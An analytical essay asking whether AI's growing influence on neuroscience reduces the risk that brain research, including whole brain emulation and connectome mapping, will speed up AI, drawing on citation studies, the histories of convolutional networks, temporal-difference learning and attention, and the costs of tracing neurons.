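# Does AI's growing influence on neuroscience reduce the risk that brain research will speed up AI?

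## Why might brain research speed up AI, and what would a reversal change?

A whole brain emulation is a proposed computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce that brain's behaviour. Nobody has built one, even for a worm. Some advocates want a test bed for neuroscience and psychiatry, some hope to outlive their bodies, and some think that software copied from a human would be easier to trust than an artificial intelligence that engineers design from scratch.

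Well before anyone can copy a whole brain, neuroscientists should have learned a good deal about how brains perceive, remember and learn, and AI developers could use that knowledge. A gain in AI capabilities from brain research done for another purpose is called a spillover. People who regard advanced AI as dangerous have been arguing about spillovers since at least 2011.

Since then, deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, has become the leading approach in AI. Much of the visible exchange between the two fields now seems to run from machine learning to neuroscience. "Reversed flow" is the claim that more tools and ideas now pass in that direction than in the other. Testing it takes evidence about who borrowed what from whom. If the claim is true, its effect on the original worry depends on how brain research might speed up AI, which is more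 complicated than people usually assume.

### Copying a brain in three steps

In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons divides the work into three steps: recording a brain's activity, reconstructing its wiring, and using both sets of data to model the brain digitally. Schons, a physician, led a long 2025 report on the state of the field, and his numbers show roughly how far each step has progressed.

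Recording means measuring when individual neurons fire in a living animal. Researchers do this with implanted electrodes or by engineering neurons to glow when active and filming them through a microscope. Optical methods can follow about a million cells at about 20 readings a second, but a mouse has about 70 million neurons. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any adult animal's brain. According to Schons, the best coverage so far is half of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, for a few minutes.

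Researchers map the brain's wiring from dead tissue. Technicians cut the brain into ultra-thin slices and image each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting map, called a connectome, shows the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses through which they signal to one another. Complete connectomes exist for ten worms and two fruit flies. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and a human has about 86 billion.

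In the modelling step, researchers represent each neuron as a set of equations with adjustable parameters, such as how fast the neuron recovers after firing or how strong a synapse is. They tune the parameters until the digital neurons behave like the recorded ones. Researchers have enough computing power to do this for small animals, since a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. But they lack the data to set the parameters correctly.

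*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an older roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides the work differently, into three capabilities: scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a software model, and simulating the model. It has no separate step for recording from live animals. One of its main open questions was whether researchers can infer a neuron's function from its anatomy, and Schons's insistence on activity data shows that the question is still open.

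On either plan, if emulation is possible at all, people will probably spend decades accumulating partial knowledge of the brain before they can emulate one. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a ladder of success that starts with a parts list, a complete scan and a database. The higher rungs are a model that produces generic brain activity such as sleep or waking, then one with the full range of a species' behaviour and learning, and then a model of one individual. They also count emulations of single pieces, such as a retina or a circuit in the visual cortex, as milestones. Schons thinks a good model of a fly or a larval fish could arrive in three to eight years. He guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s, with an error margin of 20 to 50 years, and he expects even that to be a generic brain pooled from many donors.

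A fruit fly model published by a group at UC Berkeley in 2024 illustrates partial success. The researchers fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons of a complete wiring diagram of the fly's brain and let the activity spread. The firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced feeding and grooming. But the team had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, and the model cannot fly, court or learn, so an AI company would probably have little use for it.

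### Neuromorphic AI and neuromorphic chips

The feared product of this partial knowledge of how brains compute is neuromorphic AI. It doesn't copy any particular brain, so it has no one's memories or character. For example, researchers might work out the rule by which the cortex strengthens and weakens its synapses, write that rule into a program, and train the program on any task they choose. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the roadmap, discusses neuromorphic AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), though the term was already in use by then.

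The word "neuromorphic" also describes a type of hardware that has little to do with neuromorphic AI in Bostrom's sense. The University of Pittsburgh (2025) describes neuromorphic chips as keeping memory and processing close together, where conventional computers separate them, and as having units that communicate only when an event occurs, roughly as neurons do. Their main attraction is that they could use less power. These chips could run ordinary algorithms, and neuromorphic AI could run on the same graphics processors as other AI. News about brain-like chips is therefore weak evidence, in either direction, about whether brain research is helping anyone build more capable AI.

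### The spillover argument

Advocates of emulation have mostly presented its possible spillover into AI as a benefit. Sandberg and Bostrom list AI among the applications of partial results on the first page of their introduction. They later write that success with parts of the project could help AI if someone managed to simulate the cortex's small circuits and learning rules efficiently as a general learning system. Schons likewise values emulations as a way to study computational solutions found in nature so that people can use them elsewhere. People who think AI is already arriving too fast would see this spillover as a risk.

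Laid out in full, the worry needs four premises:

1. Brain research yields principles before it yields emulations.
2. Engineers can turn those principles into algorithms.
3. AI developers would adopt the algorithms.
4. The result is AI that arrives earlier, or is less safe, than it would otherwise have been.

The claim that principles come early is less secure than the ladder of milestones suggests. A central hypothesis of the 2008 roadmap is that one can emulate a brain without understanding it. Emulation requires a database of components and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, but not an explanation of why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, the consensus was to model brains at about the level of individual spiking neurons, possibly with their membrane currents and chemistry. That level is attractive partly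 because it takes far less understanding than modelling whole brain regions by their function. If this is right, researchers could in theory emulate a working brain while learning few general principles along the way.

Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation needs some functional understanding, if only to know which data matter and to test the results, and they call beneficial spin-offs indispensable to the project. Plasticity is another reason to worry that emulation research will speed up AI. Schons says any viable emulation must model plasticity, the change of wiring through activity. An emulation that can learn has to contain the brain's learning rule or something that does the same job, and a learning rule is what an AI developer would most like to have. The developer may be able to use the rule even if nobody understands why it works.

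Early critics questioned the step from principles to algorithms. The Singularity Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published a short report on a workshop it held in 2011, and readers discussed it on the forum LessWrong in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. One reader doubted the report's argument that neuromorphic AI would probably precede emulation, because having good models of neurons leaves you about as far from neuromorphic AI as having transistors leaves you from ordinary AI. Another replied that neurons, unlike transistors, have already been optimised by evolution for making intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to put them together. Some of its subsystems are also simpler than others and should be understood first.

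Both arguments have merit, and which is stronger depends on how closely the brain's methods are tied to its biological materials. Two talks at a 2023 workshop in Oxfordshire support different answers. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises one by Mitya Chklovskii of the Simons Foundation, who proposed that neurons act as feedback controllers and learn from locally available information. If so, they don't need backpropagation, the procedure of sending error signals backwards through a network that developers use to train nearly all of today's artificial networks. His hypothesis about what a neuron does can be written as an algorithm almost as it stands. At the same meeting, Barry Bentley reported that, in worms, a synapse connects only about 1% of the pairs of neurons with correlated activity. Signals that bypass the synapses may carry much of the communication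 between neurons, in which case both emulators and AI developers would learn much less than they might hope from a wiring diagram alone.

A developer then has to want to use the algorithm. One who can already improve a product by training a larger network on more data will switch to a brain-derived method only if, at the same cost, it outperforms methods that thousands of engineers have spent years refining. Developers also need access to the algorithm. Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher at the 2023 workshop, stressed keeping technical insights from emulation research confidential, which makes sense only if one thinks developers would be interested in them.

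The last premise combines two harms that can occur separately: advanced AI could arrive sooner, and it could be less safe. A trick from the brain that halved the cost of training would bring advanced AI closer without making it any harder to understand. Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI less safe because its builders could succeed without fully understanding what they were building. In 2014 the natural comparison was with AI that people had designed on principles they understood. Today's leading systems are trained networks that their own makers only partly understand, so neuromorphic AI seems less unsafe by comparison than it did then. The worry that advanced AI will arrive sooner has not weakened in the same way.

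### The order of arrival

Whether any of this is a reason to hold back brain research depends on which technology one wants to arrive first. Sandberg and Bostrom hardly took a view on this in 2008, and their workshop deliberately left social consequences for later. They mentioned the risk that AI would overtake brain emulation, and noted that some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation would then vanish. They were more interested in the order in which scanning, interpretation and simulation mature. If computing power comes last, the public will see emulations of steadily more complex animals and have time to adapt. If scanning resolution, interpretation or the modelling of neurons comes last, a small project with plenty of spare computing power could move quite suddenly from emulating simple brains to emulating complex ones. Bostrom repeats the point in his book, according to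 *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the notes for an online reading group.

By 2014 he was treating the order of arrival as a strategic question. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adapts its list of considerations from his book. In favour of emulation, it lists people's long experience of understanding human minds, the chance that an emulation would keep human motives, and the warning that success with simple animals would give. Against it, the profile says that emulation research speeds up one form of transformative AI by definition, and that its data could give the insight that helps somebody build neuromorphic AI instead. People might also go on to build a more capable artificial system after emulation, so that humanity would face two dangerous transitions when it might have faced only one.

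According to the same reading group's summary in *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but its effect on total risk is unclear once the second is included. Promoting emulation looks better to someone who doubts that people can solve the problem of controlling AI, expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time, and worries less about neuromorphic AI. The spillover therefore matters a good deal in his assessment, because emulation may well be safer, but promoting it may still be a mistake if the work leads to neuromorphic AI instead.

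Opinion among people who work on the question seems to have shifted in the same way. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll from a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority thought emulation would allow a safer entrance to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Two years later, participants in the Singularity Institute's workshop came down against accelerating emulation technology. Their tiebreaker was that a push on the technology would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, which they thought was worse. The two results are compatible, because the first group was judging emulation itself, while the second was judging whether to speed up its development.

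The 2011 group also put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI built from scratch came first. The figure should not be relied on, because it comes from opinions at one two-day meeting whose own report acknowledged many shortcomings in how they were gathered. Foresight Institute noted in 2023 that there was still no consensus on whether the neuroscience behind emulation would boost AI without helping safety, even as shorter forecasts for AI led some people to ask whether emulation could be sped up. Some critics now call emulation research harmful on balance.

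### What a reversed flow would touch

Suppose that machine learning really does send more to neuroscience than it gets back. Two of the four premises then look weaker.

Engineers would have a harder time extracting new algorithms from neuroscience, because neuroscientists who interpret the brain with models borrowed from AI will tend to describe what they find in terms of those models. AI developers who read that a brain region works rather like a network already in use learn something about brains but gain no new method. Developers would also be less likely to adopt ideas from neuroscience, because they have little reason to search its journals when their own methods keep improving and neuroscientists come to them for ideas.

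However, a reversal can only weaken the worry, not remove it, because it compares the flow of ideas in both directions, and the worry concerns only the flow from neuroscience to AI. Suppose, for illustration, that ten useful ideas a year once passed from neuroscience to AI and one came back, and that today ten still pass to AI while a hundred come back. The flow has reversed, but neuroscience contributes as much to AI as before. Counting ideas may also be the wrong approach, since a single idea that let AI learn from far less data could matter more than a hundred minor ones.

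The other two premises do not depend on which field influences the other more. Brain research yields principles before emulations because of how the research proceeds, and better tools from AI would, if anything, bring the principles sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom remark that powerful AI could greatly accelerate neuroscience, and perhaps emulation with it, in the same paragraph where they describe how partial emulation could help AI. If a developer did adopt a powerful algorithm from the brain, the harm would be the same however many software tools neuroscience had taken from AI in the meantime.

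Much of the confusion comes from conflating three claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI owes little to neuroscience, a historical claim that we can settle by tracing where the important ideas in AI came from. The second is that AI now helps neuroscience, which we can check by looking at which AI tools neuroscientists use and whether they work. The third is a forecast that neuroscience has nothing left to offer AI. Only the third, if true, would be enough by itself to rule out the worry that brain research will speed up AI.

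Neither AI's past debt to neuroscience nor its growing influence on the field shows whether brain research will speed up AI. AI research may have drawn heavily on neuroscience and already used everything useful. Or it may have drawn on it very little because, until recently, neuroscientists had too little data to explain how brains learn. Recording half of a worm's neurons for a few minutes, for example, is not enough. If poor data is the reason, AI's help to neuroscience makes future spillover more likely, because it helps improve the data. If the reason is that brains solve their problems in ways that suit cells but not computers, better data will change little for AI.

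## Has the direction of influence reversed, and how could one tell?

To show that the direction of influence between neuroscience and AI has reversed, one needs to know how much each field influenced the other at some earlier date and how much each influences the other now. People who claim a reversal usually know only one of these four quantities, AI's current influence on neuroscience, because they can see that neuroscientists use a lot of machine learning, and they guess at the other three.

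Two methods work better. Counting citations between AI and neuroscience papers covers a huge number of papers but shows little about what any author took from another. Tracing where the inventors of an important AI design got the idea shows much more, though only about one design at a time.

### Tools one way, classical concepts the other

Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra's Center for Neuroscience and Cell Biology, presents a citation analysis in *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), published by The Transmitter, a news site for neuroscientists. He concludes that the connection between the fields is real and gaining momentum, but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, while much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts.

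The influence of tools is hard to compare with the influence of concepts. A neuroscientist who uses an artificial network to sort recordings saves months of work without necessarily changing her mind about how the brain works. An AI researcher who borrows a concept from neuroscience may build a whole research programme on it, or may only mention it in an introduction. Each case adds one citation to the count. Duarte's result therefore supports the claim that influence has reversed for tools, but it can't show which field has had more influence on the other's ideas.

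Duarte thinks AI's recent achievements owe surprisingly little of their machinery and operating principles to neuroscience. He also wants more exchange between the two fields, which gives him some reason to describe the current exchange as limited. But he could also have argued for more exchange by emphasizing neuroscience's past successes, and he didn't.

Two commentaries on the analysis appear on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page, which covers research on brains and artificial networks together. One argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence on AI, and the other that the absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers is substantial and rising.

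Measuring the share of AI papers that cite neuroscience can give a different answer from counting them. Suppose AI researchers publish 10,000 papers in one year and 5% of them, or 500, cite neuroscience. If they publish 100,000 some years later and 1%, or 1,000, cite it, the share has fallen fivefold while the count has doubled.

Both figures are correct. The share measures how much a typical AI researcher relies on neuroscience, while the count is a better guide to the chance that someone is trying out an idea from the brain. For spillovers I would put more weight on the count, because only one group needs to get a brain-derived method to work before everyone else can copy it.

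Counts have their own distortion when one field grows quickly. Neuroscientists would cite more AI papers even if they had no greater interest in AI, simply because there are more AI papers to cite. One can correct for this by comparing the actual number of citations with the number expected if authors chose their references at random:

ratio = citations from neuroscience to AI ÷ (all references in neuroscience papers × AI's share of the citable literature)

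Suppose neuroscientists list a million references in a year and AI makes up 2% of the citable literature. If they chose references at random, they would cite AI 20,000 times. If they actually cite it 10,000 times, the ratio of actual to expected citations is 0.5. If AI later grows to 8% of the literature and neuroscientists cite it 40,000 times in a million references, the ratio is still 0.5. They cite AI four times as often because there is four times as much of it to cite, not because they are more inclined to cite it.

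The second commentary also depends on which papers count as neuro-inspired. In *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?*, Bavaresco (2026) asks how much of that label is fact and how much is metaphor. A "brain-like" program could resemble one part of the brain, such as the hippocampus, which is involved in memory, and have nothing in common with another, such as V1, which processes simple visual features. A count of papers that use the label will therefore mix those that borrow from neuroscience with those that use the label only as a metaphor.

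The same commentary points out that many design choices in current AI tools parallel purported properties of the brain. The parallels may well be real, but engineers and evolution can arrive at the same solution separately, so finding out whether one led to the other requires looking at the history of particular designs.

### AI inside neuroscience

The flow of AI into neuroscience is easier to measure. Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, collected articles that 421 neuroscience journals published between 1970 and 2019, and kept those with at least ten references and at least ten citations. They classed an article as AI-related if its title or abstract contained a term from a list of AI keywords. About 3% of the articles qualified (26,374 of roughly 856,000). The share grew slowly at the end of the 1980s, levelled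 off around 1995, and climbed quickly from 2007 to reach 10% at the end of the period.

That 10% figure is rough. The team drew its journals from two databases that define neuroscience differently. One of them classes *Neurocomputing*, a journal in the sample, only as computer science, and engineering papers in such journals raise the share. Leaving out conference proceedings and preprints, where AI researchers publish much of their work, probably lowers it. The ten-citation rule also excludes more of the newest articles, which have had the least time to collect citations, so the sample for the last few years over-represents work that is cited quickly.

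The growth appears to have continued in more recent counts. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University tracks English-language articles that combine AI and neuroscience. From 2019 to 2024, authors in India contributed to 3,993 of them, compared with 2,868 for the United States and 2,839 for China. Output grew by 254% in India, 144% in China and 57% in the United States. India's articles make up 24% of the total, which implies about 16,600 worldwide. American articles average nearly twice as many citations as Indian ones (25.6 against 13.4), so the countries with the fastest growth may not have the most influence. The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page also reports that the most-cited neuroscience papers of the past 30 years reflect the surge in AI research.

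Much of the growth in AI-related articles seems to come from newcomers who brought their methods with them and mostly work with each other, rather than from neuroscientists in general taking up AI. Fontaine and colleagues found two main groups writing these articles. People trained in neuroscience, mostly on its biomedical and clinical side, wrote few each. People who had trained in mathematics, engineering or the physical sciences and then moved into neuroscience wrote many more. Together, the two groups have become increasingly isolated from other neuroscientists in the co-authorship network, and they tend to publish in a small set of journals.

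The team also found that the citations this work receives soon after publication used to come mainly from clinical and biomedical fields, but have shifted towards technical ones. This could be a route back into AI, with engineers reading neuroscience journals, but it could equally be engineers citing other engineers who published in *Neurocomputing*. The data on journals alone can't separate the two.

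*A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) used the same collection of articles to examine where in neuroscience AI had spread. A language model turned each article's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for articles on similar topics. Fontaine compressed these lists into positions on a flat map and used an algorithm to divide the map into nine clusters, each covering a broad topic. He then checked how central AI concepts were to each cluster's vocabulary, and whether authors in one cluster cited AI work from another.

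AI grew together with research on neurodegenerative diseases in particular, starting in the 1990s. The AI technologies that researchers produced in one subfield mostly stayed there. Both patterns make AI's influence on neuroscience look less like a general change in how people think about the brain. A program that spots early dementia in brain scans is useful to neurologists, but it needn't give anyone a new idea about how brains compute, let alone one that an AI company could use.

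Both of Fontaine's studies end before large language models came into wide use, and neither measures how much AI researchers take from neuroscience. The studies establish that AI's influence on neuroscience grew, and roughly when, but not that it overtook neuroscience's influence on AI.

### What citations leave out

The commentary about citation graphs proposes tracing the people who carried ideas between the fields, though it acknowledges that this is less quantitative. There are many such people. Demis Hassabis was a cognitive neuroscientist before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist, spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while holding an appointment at Stanford. Someone like that can suggest an approach in a meeting without anyone ever citing the paper that gave him the idea.

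But careers are ambiguous evidence. A company may hire a neuroscientist for her knowledge of brains, or for her mathematical skill and experience with messy data. Ideally one would ask what she built there, and whether a colleague without a neuroscience background would have built the same thing. People also move in the other direction, as the engineers in Fontaine and colleagues' data did.

People also stop citing the source of an idea once the idea becomes standard, which the sociologist Robert Merton called obliteration by incorporation. A programmer who builds an image classifier today takes the main components from a software library and has no reason to cite the physiologists whose recordings helped suggest the design. Neuroscientists also eventually stop citing the origins of the AI software they use every day, but the effect probably hides more of neuroscience's contributions to AI,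 because those are older.

Unpublished work in industry is harder to account for, because the leading AI companies publish little about how they train their best models. If one of them adopted a learning rule from neuroscience last year, it would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret, and no citation would record it. This secrecy mostly hides neuroscience's influence on AI, which is the direction that matters for spillovers. So citation counts probably understate that influence, as the commentary says, but nobody knows by how much.

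### Where three designs came from

Samuel Gershman, a neuroscientist at Harvard, takes the historical approach in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024). He responds to claims such as that of Anthony Zador and colleagues, who called neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI. Gershman concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

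For each design, we can ask whether the brain finding came first, whether the inventors knew about it, and whether the part they borrowed makes the design work. For convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision for years, the answer to the first two questions is yes. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and found what they called simple cells, each of which responds to light in a particular small region. Kunihiko Fukushima based a network called the neocognitron on their results in 1980. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained the first practical convolutional network with backpropagation to recognise handwritten digits.

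Gershman sees trouble on the third question. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so all the units in one layer are shifted copies of one another. The cells in Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper were not copies of one another. Their responsive regions differed in shape and symmetry and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of the visual field, and some cells responded to one eye while others responded to both. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel reported that the regions get larger away from the centre of gaze, which also contradicts the assumption of identical copies.

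That false assumption turned out to be very useful because it greatly reduces the number of weights a network has to learn. For example, a filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels has 25 adjustable weights and fits into a 28-by-28 image in 576 positions. Sharing one set of weights across all positions means the network learns 25 weights instead of 14,400.

Gershman is right that engineers didn't find weight sharing in the data, but his argument shows only that they simplified what they took. Someone who reads that many similar cells respond to different parts of a scene, and decides to treat the cells as identical, has still used the physiology. This is the clearest of the three cases in which a brain finding helped to cause a design, and Gershman says that studies of the visual system undoubtedly inspired this one.

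It also took a long time. Twenty-one years passed between Hubel and Wiesel's first paper and the neocognitron, and another nine before a practical network. If such long delays are normal, Duarte's finding that AI researchers mostly use classical concepts is less reassuring than it seems. It might mean that recent brain research has nothing useful to them, or that they haven't used it yet.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, has a different history. Its central method is temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow from each situation, and revises it at every step:

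V(now) ← V(now) + α × [reward + γ × V(next) − V(now)]

α sets how fast the learner changes its estimates, and γ sets how much it discounts later rewards. If α is 0.1, γ is 1, and a situation valued at 0.2 leads without reward to one valued at 0.8, the error in brackets is 0.6 and the first situation's estimate rises to 0.26. The learner has used a better prediction to improve its earlier one before receiving any reward.

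Sutton and Barto knew the research on animal learning well. Gershman compares their 1981 and 1990 publications on classical conditioning, the process by which an animal learns that one event predicts another. Both drew on largely the same experiments, but only the second uses temporal-difference learning. If the experiments had been a powerful source of inspiration, he argues, Sutton and Barto would have found the algorithm in 1981. In between, they worked out the structure of the engineering problem, and this led to the better account of animals. The well-known evidence linking the method to dopamine came later.

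This is good evidence that the animal data were not enough to produce the algorithm, but weaker evidence that they were unnecessary. Sutton and Barto might not have worked on that problem at all if psychologists hadn't spent decades studying how animals learn to predict rewards. Even if that is true, the influence came from psychology, and very little of it came from findings about the brain itself.

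The case for attention, which Gershman does not examine, is the weakest of the three. Attention is the core mechanism of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. For each word in a text, the network calculates how relevant the other words are, then mixes in information from them in proportion. Machine translation researchers introduced a version of it in 2014 to fix a practical problem. Their networks had to compress each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and they did badly on long sentences. Giving the network access to the individual words helped a great deal.

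The name "attention" comes from psychology, and the inventors may have had the psychological idea in mind. But attention in people is usually thought of as a way to cope with limited capacity, since concentrating on one conversation means missing the others. A standard transformer instead compares every word with every other word available to it, which takes more computation. Both give some inputs more weight than others, but it would be hard to name a finding about the brain that the transformer's design depends on.

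Three cases can't settle the whole history, and the choice of cases favours Gershman's argument. He names early work on artificial neurons by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, and later by Frank Rosenblatt, as another standard example of brain-inspired AI, but sets it aside to concentrate on more specific contributions. Yet the idea of computing with networks of simple connected units is arguably the biggest idea AI has taken from the study of the brain, and all of deep learning uses it.

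### What counts as neuroscience

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017), which argues that neuroscience has been, and will remain, important for generating ideas in AI. It defines neuroscience broadly, covering every field that studies the brain or the behaviour it produces, including psychology.

Reinforcement learning is a contribution from neuroscience under that definition, but mostly isn't if neuroscience means research on nervous tissue. A good part of the disagreement between Hassabis and Gershman comes from which definition they use. The narrower one is relevant to the worry about whole brain emulation, because emulation research means recording neurons and mapping their connections. That AI has successfully borrowed from experiments on conditioning is little evidence of what a connectome would do for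 it.

Hassabis and colleagues also give a reason to expect more borrowing from neuroscience. They argue that there are a vast number of possible designs for a generally intelligent machine, that probably very few would work, and that it makes sense to study the brain because it is the only existing proof that one does. This argument was reasonable in 2017, but it has lost some force since. Developers have made much progress by training larger networks on more data, and working designs now look less rare than the argument assumes. It could still be right about abilities that current systems lack.

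"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" stated in 2017 that exchange between the two fields had already become much less common as both grew more complex. The concession is notable because the paper argued for more exchange and came from DeepMind, a company built on the idea that neuroscience and AI belong together.

In later testimony, researchers mostly agree about the present but differ about the future. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), Ankit Patel, who holds posts in both neuroscience and electrical engineering, said that building powerful AI models no longer requires insight from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power. When another participant asked whether new findings about brain dynamics were already informing AI, he replied that the specific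 architectural patterns neuroscientists have found rarely appear in AI. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, described a "virtuous cycle" in which each field supplies the other with hypotheses and methods, and thought it unhelpful to treat the exchange as a transaction.

Sussillo has worked in both universities and companies. According to the summary of The Transmitter's interview with him, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still yield insights for AI in the long term. This is compatible with Patel's remark, since an engineer who doesn't need neuroscience today could still benefit from a discovery in ten years.

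Gershman's account raises a more basic doubt about whether the direction of influence reversed at all. He argues that neuroscientists have always imported their main theoretical ideas from other fields. Information theory gave them models of efficient coding in the senses, statistical mechanics gave them models of memory, and statistical decision theory gave them models of how animals weigh evidence. Nobody discovered these frameworks by studying neurons. If he is right, ideas flowed mostly towards neuroscience long before deep learning, and after about 2007 the main change was that neuroscientists imported more tools and methods from AI. AI would then never have had a period of borrowing heavily from the brain, and the few major ideas it did take from neuroscience, such as the artificial neuron and the convolutional network, date from a time when neuroscientists could record only a handful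 of cells at once.

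## Which research tools has AI given neuroscience?

Neuroscientists mostly use AI for work that people once did by hand and could not do fast enough. The most important AI tool for whole brain emulation is software that traces neurons through images of dead tissue, because tracing a large brain by hand would take far more labour than anyone could pay for. Other tools sort electrical recordings, track how animals move, generate test images and predict the results of experiments.

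### Tracing neurons

An electron microscope produces a stack of grey images, which software aligns into one three-dimensional picture made of voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels. Axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, are the hardest things to follow in this picture. The thinnest are about 50 nanometres wide (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*), and researchers usually want voxels of 10 to 20 nanometres, so a thin axon may be only three to five voxels across. *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (Jain and Januszewski, Google, 2018) reported that even a cubic millimetre of brain can generate over 1,000 terabytes of data at this resolution. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres.

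The software has to decide which cell each voxel belongs to. One common design, the flood-filling network, traces one cell at a time, starting from a single voxel inside it. The network receives a small block of the image around that voxel and a record of the voxels already assigned to the cell, and estimates the probability that each voxel in the block belongs to the same cell. If the probability is high at the edge of the block, the program moves the block in that direction and repeats the process. When it finds no more voxels to add, it picks a new starting point. Developers train the network on images of small pieces of tissue in which people have coloured in every cell by hand.

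Even a very accurate network will make mistakes on long axons. An axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart. A network that made one mistake in every 10,000 images would make an average of five on an axon of that length, and fewer than 1% of such axons would have no mistakes.

The software makes two kinds of mistakes. In a split error, it breaks one neuron into several pieces, often where an axon is thin or a slice of tissue is damaged. The map then loses connections, because nobody knows which neuron the synapses on a detached piece belong to. In a merge error, the software joins two neurons into one, which creates false connections because the map shows a single neuron with the synapses of both. Developers can trade one kind of error for the other. For example, a program that stops at every doubtful voxel will make fewer merges but leave more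 splits.

People then proofread the result by cutting false joins and attaching missing pieces. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* reports over 50 person-years of proofreading for a map of roughly 25,000 fruit fly neurons, or about four working hours per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated. According to E11 Bio (2025), a non-profit that develops mapping methods, researchers made more than a million manual fixes to trace about 1,500 of them, or over 650 per neuron. Those neurons came from a cubic millimetre of visual cortex that holds an estimated 120,000, so after years of work people had carefully corrected only slightly more than 1%.

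Still, automation has helped make mapping neurons much cheaper. Researchers traced all 300 neurons of the first worm connectome by hand, at an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent larval zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron, and credit faster microscopes as well as AI for the drop.

### What a mouse connectome would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a plan for mapping an entire mouse brain. As Schons summarises it, imaging would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading another $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. At $7–21 billion, proofreading would cost $100–300 for each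 of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons.

In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, written for E11 Bio, Payne (2024) says that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost. His own breakdown of the Wellcome figures doesn't quite support this, because it includes about $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images. That would make proofreading 86% of the total at the low end of its cost range and 95% at the high end. Proofreading is still clearly the main expense.

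Schons now sees a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron, including imaging. He bases this on three advances, but only PATHFINDER, a tracing system that Google Research released in May 2025, is mainly an AI advance. It first segments the images, then finds possible ways to join the fragments and rates how plausible the resulting shapes are as neurons. An axon that makes an impossible turn, for example, is probably two axons joined by mistake.

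Schons reports that PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. This is presumably the amount covered per hour of human work, since a rate for the software alone would depend on how many computers ran it. In the abstract of *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues report that the system made about a tenth as many errors as the previous best method on axons from mouse cortex. They calculate that this would raise proofreading throughput by up to 84 times relative to earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain. Schons's figure is consistent with an 84-fold increase if the earlier estimate was 800 cubic microns an hour.

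An 84-fold saving would reduce Wellcome's proofreading bill to between $83 million and $250 million. The saving is smaller when calculated from the hourly rate. At 67,200 cubic microns an hour, proofreading a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. That is 27 times less than Wellcome's figure of 100,000, and would leave a bill of roughly $260–780 million. On either calculation PATHFINDER removes most of the proofreading cost, but it can't deliver a $100 million connectome by itself, especially as it doesn't make imaging cheaper.

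The other two advances are supposed to make up the difference. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue with a polymer until a light microscope can resolve its synapses. Payne expects this to cost a tenth as much as electron microscopy. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, adds a barcode to each neuron. Viruses deliver genes for 18 proteins, and each neuron makes a random combination of them, out of 2¹⁸ (262,144) possibilities. Software can then use matching barcodes to identify separated fragments of the same neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single colour.

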